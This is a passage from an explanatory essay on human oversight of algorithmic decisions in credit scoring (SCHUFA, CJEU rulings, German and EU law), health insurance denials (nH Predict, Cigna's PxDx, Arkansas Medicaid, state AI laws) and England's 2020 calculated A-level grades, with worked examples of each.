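So neither of them has both the ability and the authority that the Delft group considers necessary for meaningful human control. Hubrig describes how, for years, the bank referred applicants to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that it supplied a non-binding probability and the bank decided. The CJEU's ruling stops SCHUFA from using that answer to avoid explaining its scores, but it does less for applicants who want a person to reconsider the loan.

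### What an explanation has to contain

The leading case on explanations is about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile phone company turned down a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. This surprised her, because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. CK still had to go back to court to enforce that decision, and the second court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

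On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU ruled that CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could work out from it why they were refused. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* interprets the judgment to mean that if the agency has told a customer one result and used another, it must explain the one it used.

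Suppose that an agency starts everyone at 600 points, deducts 80 for a missed payment and 50 for having lived at an address for less than a year. The bank's cut-off is 500. Our applicant has both marks against her:

600 − 80 − 50 = 470

She would pass with 550 points without the missed payment, or with 520 if she had lived at her address for longer. Either fact is far more useful to her than the number 470, because she can apply something like the tracking test to her own case and ask whether the result would change if the relevant facts did. But an agency could mention only the address without saying anything false, and she may never learn that the missed payment lowered her score more, or that the entry is a mistake. An explanation of this kind is therefore adequate only if it covers the factors that mattered most.

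The loan officer needs the same information. Suppose the applicant brings a letter from her old bank admitting that it caused the missed payment by mistake. An officer who knows that the missed payment lowered the score by 80 points can treat the score as 550 and approve the loan. An officer who sees only 470 does not know whether the agency counted the missed payment or has already corrected the entry. She can follow the score or override it on a hunch. Either way, she has formal authority over the result, but she cannot control how the score affects it because she cannot tell when the score is wrong.

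Real scores can be harder to explain than this one. In a model built by machine learning, a missed payment might lower one person's score by 80 points and another's by 10, depending on what else is in their files. The officer then has no fixed table to consult, and someone has to estimate the effect for each applicant. If the estimate is poor, she may correct for something that hardly affected the score. To have control here, she needs both an explanation and a reason to trust it.

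Agencies object that competitors could copy their weights if they revealed them. Applicants might also learn how to improve a score without becoming any safer to lend to. Under the CJEU's ruling, an authority or court receives the allegedly secret material and weighs the interests in each case, and national law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This prevents agencies from deciding for themselves what stays secret, but most customers who want a €10 phone contract would probably find another phone company rather than go through so much procedure.

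On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a simpler score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 250, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026). The new score runs from 0 to 999 points, and people can recalculate it themselves. SCHUFA plans to phase out the old score by the end of 2028. At least some of the old score's opacity was evidently a choice, though this doesn't show whether the new score predicts defaults as well.

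### New rules from 20 November 2026

The German government responded to the SCHUFA judgment in 2024 with a bill, published by the Bundestag, to replace section 31 with section 37a. The credit agency CRIF (2024) complained to a member of parliament that the bill did not define when a score is decisive. The bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended early, but an act of 12 May 2026 revived section 37a, which applies from 20 November 2026. The text put to the Bundestag made an exception to Article 22 for scores that someone "produces or uses", which would close the legal gap that had worried the Wiesbaden judges.

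In exchange, the law restricts what may go into a score. The restrictions listed in Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) cover age, sex, name, address data, social media data, movements on bank accounts, and sensitive data such as health. A score that relied on the applicant's postcode would now be unlawful. It is less clear whether an agency may still count how long she has lived at her address. One consumer reported that he could have this item in his SCHUFA score corrected only if he paid for an official certificate of residence.

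People also gain a right to learn which criteria determine a score and how much each one counts. Sources disagree about whether this right applies only after a refusal. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the new duty does not depend on any harm. *Verbraucher aufgepasst* (2026), a consumer guide on finanzen.net, says it covers only scores that decisively influence a company's decision, and Hubrig expects the BGH's threshold to survive. The BGH decided under the old law, so further litigation seems likely.

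The same act implements the EU's second Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in October 2023. Member states had to write it into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it a year later. Germany therefore missed the first deadline by about six months but was ready for the second.

For borrowers, the directive largely removes the problem with the word "solely", because its Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness check *involves* automated processing of personal data. The borrower can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. She can do so even if a loan officer has already examined the file carefully.

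The directive also makes the lender responsible for the review, because the borrower makes her request to the lender, who can grant the loan. The lender still needs to know which data and weights produced the score. Under the German act, a lender that refuses someone because of an agency's report must tell her which database it consulted and which categories of data were involved, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). She has to ask the agency for the weights and then take that information to the lender.

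Even so, reversals are likely to be rare. German lenders could previously grant an ordinary consumer loan unless they had serious doubts that the borrower would repay. Now repayment must be likely, and lenders must document their assessment. A reviewer therefore needs positive evidence to approve someone with a low score, but takes little risk by confirming the refusal. The act also forbids lenders to tie the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to how many applications they approve. This protects borrowers from reckless lending but does not address staff who refuse too readily. The new rules also extend to loans of up to €200 and most "buy now, pay later" purchases. Few people will ask for a human review when they are refused instalments on a purchase such as shoes.

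The right covers only consumer credit. Someone refused a flat, or an ordinary phone contract as CK was, still has to rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment.

### Reasons without review in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not specific enough. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted, but they can be brief. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four are unlikely to help, and a lender can cite "length of residence" without explaining why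 it counted against her.

Lenders that use complex models must also give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. In a May 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so opaque that the lender cannot give accurate reasons. In September 2023, the Bureau added in a second circular that lenders may not tick the closest item on its sample form if the real reason is something else. Both circulars interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which impose this duty whether or not the Bureau keeps its guidance.

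The two systems give opposite answers to the question of who decides. If an American lender refuses an applicant because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. SCHUFA told OQ much the same thing. American applicants are nonetheless better protected than OQ was, because the lender must have reasons to give. They can also get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it, and the agency must investigate those disputes.

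Neither act requires the lender to have a person reconsider the application. That may not matter much to an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt, since she can have the entry corrected and apply again. It matters more to a woman who has just spent two years caring for a parent and has signed a contract for a well-paid job. The notice may correctly state that her employment history is too short, so she has no error to dispute. She needs someone at the bank who can read the contract and is willing to lend to her because of it.

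## Medical care: insurers' algorithms and the doctor's signature

American lenders may refuse a loan without anyone looking at the application, but health insurers usually have to involve a clinician before they refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Patients have nevertheless accused several large insurers of letting software decide and using a doctor's signature to make the decision look human.

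Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. After leaving hospital he needed post-acute care, meaning nursing and rehabilitation for people not yet well enough to go home. He had a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealthcare. Medicare is the federal health insurance for older Americans, and about half of them receive it through such private plans. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action against UnitedHealth.

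### From a prediction to a limit

The dispute is about nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates what care she will need, how long she will stay and when she should leave.

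Suppose the program estimates a 16-day nursing facility stay for a woman with a broken hip. The estimate is based on patients who resembled her, but Medicare's test for covering the stay depends on her own condition. Among other things, she must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day that she can in practice get only in such a facility. If an infection sets her back a week, the estimate may still be a good average for patients like her, but it is no longer a good reason to send her home. If some of the earlier patients left because their insurers stopped paying, those coverage decisions may also bias the average.

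The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth turned this estimate into a limit. Citing an investigation by the health news site STAT, they claim that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. For our patient, 1% of 16 days is less than four hours. A target that applied to every stay would leave an employee no discretion. If it applied to the average of her cases, she could give one patient an extra week, but she would have to shorten other patients' stays to make up for it.

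They also allege that patients and doctors who ask for the program's report are told it is proprietary, and that when a patient wins an appeal, the insurer immediately asks for new medical records so it can restart the process. UnitedHealth Group denies all of this, including the target and the discipline, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

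### The company's account

In *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesman told CBS News that the tool was a guide to the help a patient might need, and that Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms determined coverage. The company gave a much fuller account in February 2026 in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*.

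By this account, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly people such as nurses and physical therapists. They may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who have eight to twelve weeks of training. The physician reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to help plan for discharge, for example by arranging care at home or ordering safety equipment in time. Since May 2023, they have used it only for patients already in a facility, not when reviewing requests for admission.

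If that is accurate, nH Predict is fairly weak decision support, since the person who refuses care never relies on it. But UnitedHealth Group also states that coordinators use the program to help schedule reviews of whether a stay is still necessary. The coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule, and Medicare requires periodic assessments. The dates still matter, because coverage can end at each review.

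Suppose that two patients both need 25 days, and that a physician who reviews either of them too early has a 10% chance of wrongly ending the stay. The program predicts 24 days for one patient, who has a single early review. It predicts 16 for the other, who has three. Treating the reviews as independent, their chances of losing coverage too soon are:

one review: 10%

three reviews: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

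The physicians in this example never see the prediction and treat both patients alike, but the software still makes one patient much more likely to be sent home. Checking whether a physician relied on the software would therefore miss part of its influence.

There is some evidence that denials rose. In an *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the magistrate judge in the case cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't isolate the program's effect, because the insurer handed its reviews to naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, and stricter reviewers could have produced the same increase.

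### A broken promise rather than a right

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act displaces the state laws on which they rested. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. The remaining question is whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members they would.

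The plaintiffs can therefore argue about human control only because their insurer promised it. An insurer with vaguer documents might not have faced this claim. The court will not decide whether Lokken needed a twentieth day of rehabilitation, because that would bring Medicare law back into the case.

Among other remedies, the plaintiffs want the difference between the premiums they paid and what they would have paid had they known about nH Predict. So experts may have to put a price on the promise that a person will decide. UnitedHealth wants to block this claim with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from recovering damages on the ground that a rate filed with a regulator was too high. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the defence came more than a year late and that they would have gathered different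 evidence had they known of it. A minute entry of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) records that the magistrate judge allowed the defence on 1 September 2026.

The plaintiffs had more success in obtaining evidence. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and whether the program was designed to replace physicians' decisions. The order also covers the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board and how the company evaluates, pays and disciplines coordinators and medical directors, but not the source code or the underlying data. This is probably the right choice for assessing human control, because a target for staff would appear in performance reviews rather than in the code.

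By late October 2026 nobody had proved the central allegation, and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request class certification and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may be postponed, because the judge has since extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. The plaintiffs there told the court in May that they needed more time to seek class certification, according to an *Order* (2026) in that case.

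### What the 90% figure measures

The plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege, "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them. Much of the media coverage repeats this figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it is based only on denials that were appealed. The plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

If patients appeal 0.2% of 1,000 denials, there are two appeals, and at a 90% success rate patients win roughly both. Nobody has examined the other 998 denials, and we cannot infer from two cases whether all of them were wrong, or none.

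The two percentages describe different groups of patients. The 0.2% comes from a study by the health research organisation KFF of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. Healthcare Dive repeated the figure in its report on the lawsuit without mentioning this. UnitedHealth objects that the 90% appears to describe all companies' Medicare Advantage plans, not just its own.

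The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US health department published better figures in June 2026 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 companies with about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members. According to PALTmed's summary, *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026), the companies denied 12% of requests overall, with rates at individual companies ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

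Out of 1,000 such denials, then, patients appealed 180 and won 171. Let *u* be the share of wrong denials among the 820 that nobody appealed. If we count every reversed denial as wrong and every upheld one as right, the error rate for all denials is:

error rate = (171 + 820*u*) / 1,000

If none of the 820 unappealed denials were wrong (*u* = 0), the overall error rate is 17%. If 20% of them were wrong, it is about 34%, and if all were wrong, it is 99%. Applying the 95% rate from the appeals to all denials assumes that patients who did not appeal had cases exactly as good as those who did.

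There are reasons to doubt that. Doctors and families are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, which would make *u* lower than 95%. But a confused patient with no family may have an excellent case and never appeal. A reversal may also reflect a document that the first reviewer never had, in which case the reviewer was wrong about the patient but not careless.

OIG's figures for other types of post-acute care show how misleading reversal rates can be when one compares them with each other. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive, and patients appealed about a third of both. Worked out per 1,000 denials, the three types of care look like this:

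| Type of care | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 180 | 171 | 820 | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | about 333 | about 143 | about 667 | 14% to 81% |
| Long-term care hospital | about 333 | about 120 | about 667 | 12% to 79% |

The 95% reversal rate represents 171 denials known to be wrong, only slightly more than the 143 at the 43% rate, even though 95% sounds far worse.

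To measure the error rate properly, doctors can re-examine a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them. OIG did this in an earlier report, published in April 2022, and found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests in its sample, from June 2019, met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered all kinds of services, so the rate for nursing care may be higher. A rate of 13% is far below 90%, but it is still bad, because it means insurers refused people care to which they were entitled.

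None of these numbers measures how often nH Predict is wrong. The program estimates the length of a stay, so a test would compare its estimates with how long patients actually needed care, including all the patients whose insurers never denied them anything. In addition, OIG's 2026 figures are about admissions, whereas Lokken's insurer cut short a stay that had already begun.

Insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials among the requests that naviHealth processed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's report on the same federal investigation. These were admission requests from June 2024. UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests a year earlier and its physicians had never relied on it. Either that account is wrong, or physicians working without the program issued denials that were almost always reversed on appeal. Removing the algorithm does not seem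 to have made doctors' decisions more reliable.

### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The two sides in the UnitedHealth case disagree about whether physicians really decide. At Cigna, another of the largest American insurers, physicians did sign the denials. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's physicians had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

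The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is much simpler than nH Predict. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers a given test or procedure justified. When a claim arrives, the software compares the code for the procedure with the code for the diagnosis. If they don't match, it puts the claim in a queue for denial. This can happen when a doctor tests a patient's vitamin D because of bone pain but the claim gives only the code for tiredness. According to ProPublica, Cigna's physicians signed off on these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

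At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take:

300,000 × 1.2 = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One doctor could do two months of this work in two and a half weeks. At that pace, nobody can read a patient's medical record, let alone judge whether the software is right about it.

Cigna called ProPublica's report misleading. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes without artificial intelligence and helps it pay doctors faster. It also stressed that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. The last point does distinguish Cigna's patients from Lokken, whose care depended on the decision. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim after treatment may get a bill for a few hundred dollars. That matters to many people but is a different kind of harm, although it may also lead her to decline the test next time.

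Cigna's defence that PxDx merely matches codes does little to justify having doctors sign denials in batches. If a mismatch is clerical, a clerk or a computer could send the claim back for correction without a doctor. If it shows that a test was medically unnecessary, someone has to consider the patient, because she may have had a good reason for the test that her doctor coded badly. Batch signing makes sense only if the insurer wants a record of a medical judgement without paying a doctor to make one.

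Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control may lie in earlier choices. A defender of PxDx could therefore argue that the physicians who drew up the list made the real decision, perhaps with great care. Their control would resemble that of a credit committee that sets a cut-off. If so, the insurer should name those physicians as responsible and let patients challenge the list, instead of presenting each denial as an individual medical review. Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx, and HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the case as still contested.

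### Nurses without discretion in Arkansas

Arkansas went further and openly took the decision away from its clinicians. The state's Medicaid programme, which serves people with low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to set their hours of care. After that, nurses still visited and went through a long questionnaire, but an algorithm used the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, which largely fixed their hours.

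After the change, Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, was to receive 32 hours of help a week instead of 56, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. Her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could see what the cut would mean but had no power to prevent it. In the Delft group's terms, the nurse had the ability to make the decision but no authority over it, the reverse of a manager who signs off scores he does not understand.

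State officials had a serious argument for the change. Two people with the same needs could get different hours of care depending on which nurse assessed them, whereas an algorithm treats the same answers in the same way. But an algorithm also repeats its mistakes. It emerged during the litigation that the software failed to take proper account of diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy. A nurse who overlooks someone's diabetes harms that person, but the software's errors affected everyone with the same condition, and the nurses who might have noticed could not correct them.

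The lawsuits won people their hours back on narrow procedural grounds. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. Neither judge held that a nurse must decide, so a state that followed the required procedures could in principle have adopted much the same system.

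### Rules on whose circumstances count

Medicare's current rules address the core of the Lokken complaint more directly than the lawsuit can. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

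The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explained in February 2024 how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end her care based on that prediction alone, and it must reassess her condition before telling her that coverage will stop. The woman with the broken hip could not lose her place on day 17 just because the program had estimated 16 days. This is in effect a tracking requirement, because the decision must change if her condition does. CMS proposed additional rules on AI later that year but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

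The guidance would allow nH Predict to be used the way UnitedHealth says it is, but not the way the plaintiffs allege. It does not obviously restrict using a prediction to choose review dates.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is worded more strictly. An algorithm may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment, so it would apply to a system like PxDx.

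Other states followed, with differences that matter:

- Texas, since September 2025, forbids the firms that review claims to let an automated system make an adverse decision "wholly or partly".
- Maryland, since October 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care.
- Nebraska, since January 2026, provides only that an algorithm may not be the *sole* basis for a denial.
- Arizona, since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial personally, to use independent medical judgement, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

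The word "sole" in Nebraska's law has the same weakness as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Arizona's law comes closest to describing what the person must do. None of these laws would have helped Lokken, since federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage. They also do not apply to the many large employers that pay for their workers' care themselves.

### Medicare's own experiment

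While states were restricting algorithms, CMS started using them in traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for very few services. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. If a provider does not request approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before payment. Software may approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. Providers may resubmit a refused request any number of times.

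There is a good case for reviewing these services. Some are expensive and do little for many of the patients who get them, and unnecessary operations cause harm. But CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for quality. A company therefore earns more when the clinician it employs or hires, who must exercise independent judgement, refuses a request. Germany guards against reckless lending by banning pay tied to approvals for credit assessors, whereas WISeR's payment rule encourages reckless refusals.

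Large savings would not show whether the clinicians exercised judgement. The savings would look the same whether they had carefully rejected useless operations or confirmed whatever the software flagged. To find out, CMS would need to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, as OIG did in 2022.

### Can a statute prevent a token signature?

Cigna's physicians had medical licences and the authority to approve claims, so a law requiring only that a doctor make the decision would not have stopped them from spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. The newer laws are better because they specify what the doctor must consider, including the patient's history, which a doctor cannot consider without opening the file. As written, the laws in California and Arizona therefore prohibit doctors from signing denials in batches this way.

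Enforcement is harder because the insurer, like the bank, holds the records of how long a doctor had a file open, how many cases she handled that day and how often she disagreed with the software. Doctors could easily satisfy a minimum time per case by leaving files open on the screen, and experiments on human oversight have found that even reviewers with ample time may accept wrong recommendations.

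Real review would also be expensive, which may be its most useful effect. If Cigna's doctors had spent ten minutes on each of those 300,000 claims, they would have needed 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. For a cheap blood test, the review could cost more than the claim. An insurer would then probably pay many small claims without argument and save its doctors for cases where their judgement matters. Members would pay for some unnecessary tests through their premiums. With token review, the insurer doesn't have to choose between paying small claims and paying doctors to review them, because each additional denial costs it almost nothing.

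Appeals also put some pressure on insurers. A Medicare Advantage patient whose stay is about to end can appeal to an organisation independent of the insurer, which can reinstate her coverage. This gives her a real way to contest the decision, and a better one than most people have when a bank refuses them a loan. But she has to appeal within days, while she is ill, and in the meantime she or her family must decide whether to risk paying for the bed.

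## Education: the exam grades calculated in England in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. Some 718,000 A-level grades, on which universities base most of their offers to 18-year-olds, were calculated instead. Pupils who disputed their grades had no exam papers to use as evidence, whereas patients who appeal against an insurer's refusal can use their medical records.

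Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, designed the calculation, and the exam boards carried it out. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report published on results day, explains each step. Teachers first estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in the exam. They also ranked all the pupils taking the subject at their school. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their results.

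For larger classes, the calculation used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. The school's results in earlier years determined how many of each grade were available, with an adjustment if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous pupils had. The ranking then determined which pupil got which grade.

### The formula

For each school *j* and each grade *k*, Ofqual calculated:

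P_kj = (1 − r_j)c_kj + r_j(c_kj + q_kj − p_kj)

This simplifies to:

P_kj = c_kj + r_j(q_kj − p_kj)

The symbols have these meanings:

- P_kj is the share of this year's pupils at the school who should get grade *k* or better in the subject.
- c_kj is the share of the school's past pupils who got grade *k* or better. For A levels, the past means 2017 to 2019.
- q_kj is the share of this year's pupils who would get grade *k* or better if they progressed like similar pupils nationally.
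- p_kj is the same national expectation for the school's past pupils.
- r_j is the share of pupils whose earlier exam results the boards could find, either this year or in the past years, whichever is lower.

For A levels, "similar" referred to results at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16. Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten groups by their average GCSE result and worked out what share of each group had got each A-level grade in the subject. In the report's example, 36.1% of the top group got an A*, the highest grade, compared with 0.2% of the sixth group.

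If this year's pupils resemble their predecessors, q and p are equal and the school gets the same spread of grades as before.

### A class of 20

Suppose a school entered 60 pupils for a subject over the three years. None got an A* or an A, 8 got a B, 18 a C, 19 a D and 12 an E, and 3 failed. All 60 were in the sixth national group. This year's class has 20 pupils, and 19 of them are also in the sixth group, but one girl's GCSE results put her in the top group. Her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*. The boards have everyone's earlier results, so r is 1.

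With the national figures from Ofqual's example, the calculation gives:

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Expected of past pupils (p) | Expected of this class (q) | Result (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.4, so 0 |
| A | 0% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 0.7, so 1 |
| B | 13.3% | 16.7% | 20.6% | 17.2% | 3.4, so 3 |
| C | 43.3% | 45.8% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 9.2, so 9 |
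| D | 75.0% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 76.1% | 15.2, so 15 |
| E | 95.0% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 19.0, so 19 |

The girl gets an A because her class is allocated no A*. She adds 0.36 of an A* to the class's allocation, which must reach at least 0.5 for the pupil ranked first to get one. A bigger class would not help, since she would add the same 0.36 to a class of 100. A second pupil like her would bring the total to 0.72, and one of the two would then get an A*. At a school where 15% of past pupils had achieved an A*, a similar class of 20 would have received three, and ranking third would have been enough for her to get one.

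The adjustment did help her, as nobody at the school had got even an A in three years, but it applied to the class as a whole. If her teachers had ranked her fifth, her GCSE results would still have earned the class an A, and another pupil would have received it. The pupil ranked twentieth, at the bottom of the list, fails because 3 of the 60 earlier pupils failed, even if her teachers expected a D.

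A last step could change the grades of pupils near a grade boundary. The exam boards turned each pupil's position into a mark, then set national grade boundaries so that overall results were close to the statistical prediction. Our pupil would have 564 marks on a scale where an A* notionally starts at 600, so the boundary would have had to fall by 36 marks for the pupil to get an A*.

This fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking test. The proper reason for giving her an A* is that she would have earned one in the exam. Once her teachers had ranked her first, nothing else about her work could raise her grade.

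### Small classes and who gained from them

Ofqual accepted that past results are a poor guide when there are only a handful of pupils. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the past entry, which stays low if either number is low:

n = 1 / (0.5/n_current + 0.5/n_past)

Ofqual used the teachers' grades if the value was below 5, ignored them if it was above 15, and combined them with the calculated grades if it was in between. A class of 6 with 18 past pupils has a value of 9, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 9)/(15 − 5), or 60%. If our pupil had been in a class of 3 with 9 past pupils, the value would have been 4.5 and she would have kept her A*.

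Teachers' grades were generous on average, so classes small enough to keep them did well. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes this small, and the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In psychology, only 8% of schools did, and the difference was half a percentage point.

Private schools tend to have small classes, while sixth-form and further education colleges often teach large groups. From 2019 to 2020, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, from 43.9% to 48.6%, and by 0.3 points at the colleges, from 20.5% to 20.8%. These figures don't isolate the effect of class size, because the pupils also changed between years. The usual comparison of private schools with state schools in general is also a little unfair, because the share at comprehensives rose from 19.8% to 21.8%, an increase of about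 a tenth, which is proportionally nearly as large as the private schools' gain. The colleges had the smallest rise in both percentage points and proportion.

Ofqual anticipated this. It could have offset the generous grades in smaller classes by lowering grades in larger ones, but that would have penalised pupils in the larger classes for other teachers' optimism, so it let the overall results rise. Pupils in large classes lost nothing in absolute terms. That is a reasonable defence of the choice, but a weaker one when pupils compete for a limited number of university places.

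### The case for overruling teachers

The calculation lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and raised 2.2%. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a difference of one grade still mattered to pupils whose university places depended on it.

But there was a good case for not simply using the teachers' grades. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Grades could also be too high overall even if teachers were honest and judged each pupil accurately. If each of ten pupils has a 70% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B, a teacher who gives each pupil the most likely grade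 awards ten As, but only about seven of them would get an A in an exam.

Schools also differed in how generously they graded. Two equally good pupils could have got different grades because one had a cautious teacher, and neither they nor a university could have known. Ofqual had no time to train teachers in a common standard, and ministers had directed it to keep national results as close as possible to those of earlier years. Inflated grades would also have been unfair to people who had taken their exams in 2019 and were applying for the same places.

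The evidence that the formula was accurate is weaker than it looks. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 data, excluding the smallest entries, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the accuracy of ordinary marking. However, the test assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly, which nobody could check in 2020. Unlike marking errors, which can affect any pupil, the formula's errors were predictable for outstanding pupils at schools without a record of top grades. Ofqual also compared results by sex, ethnicity and social background and found no evidence of bias, but group averages could not show whether an individual pupil had been treated unfairly.

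### Appeals and the withdrawal

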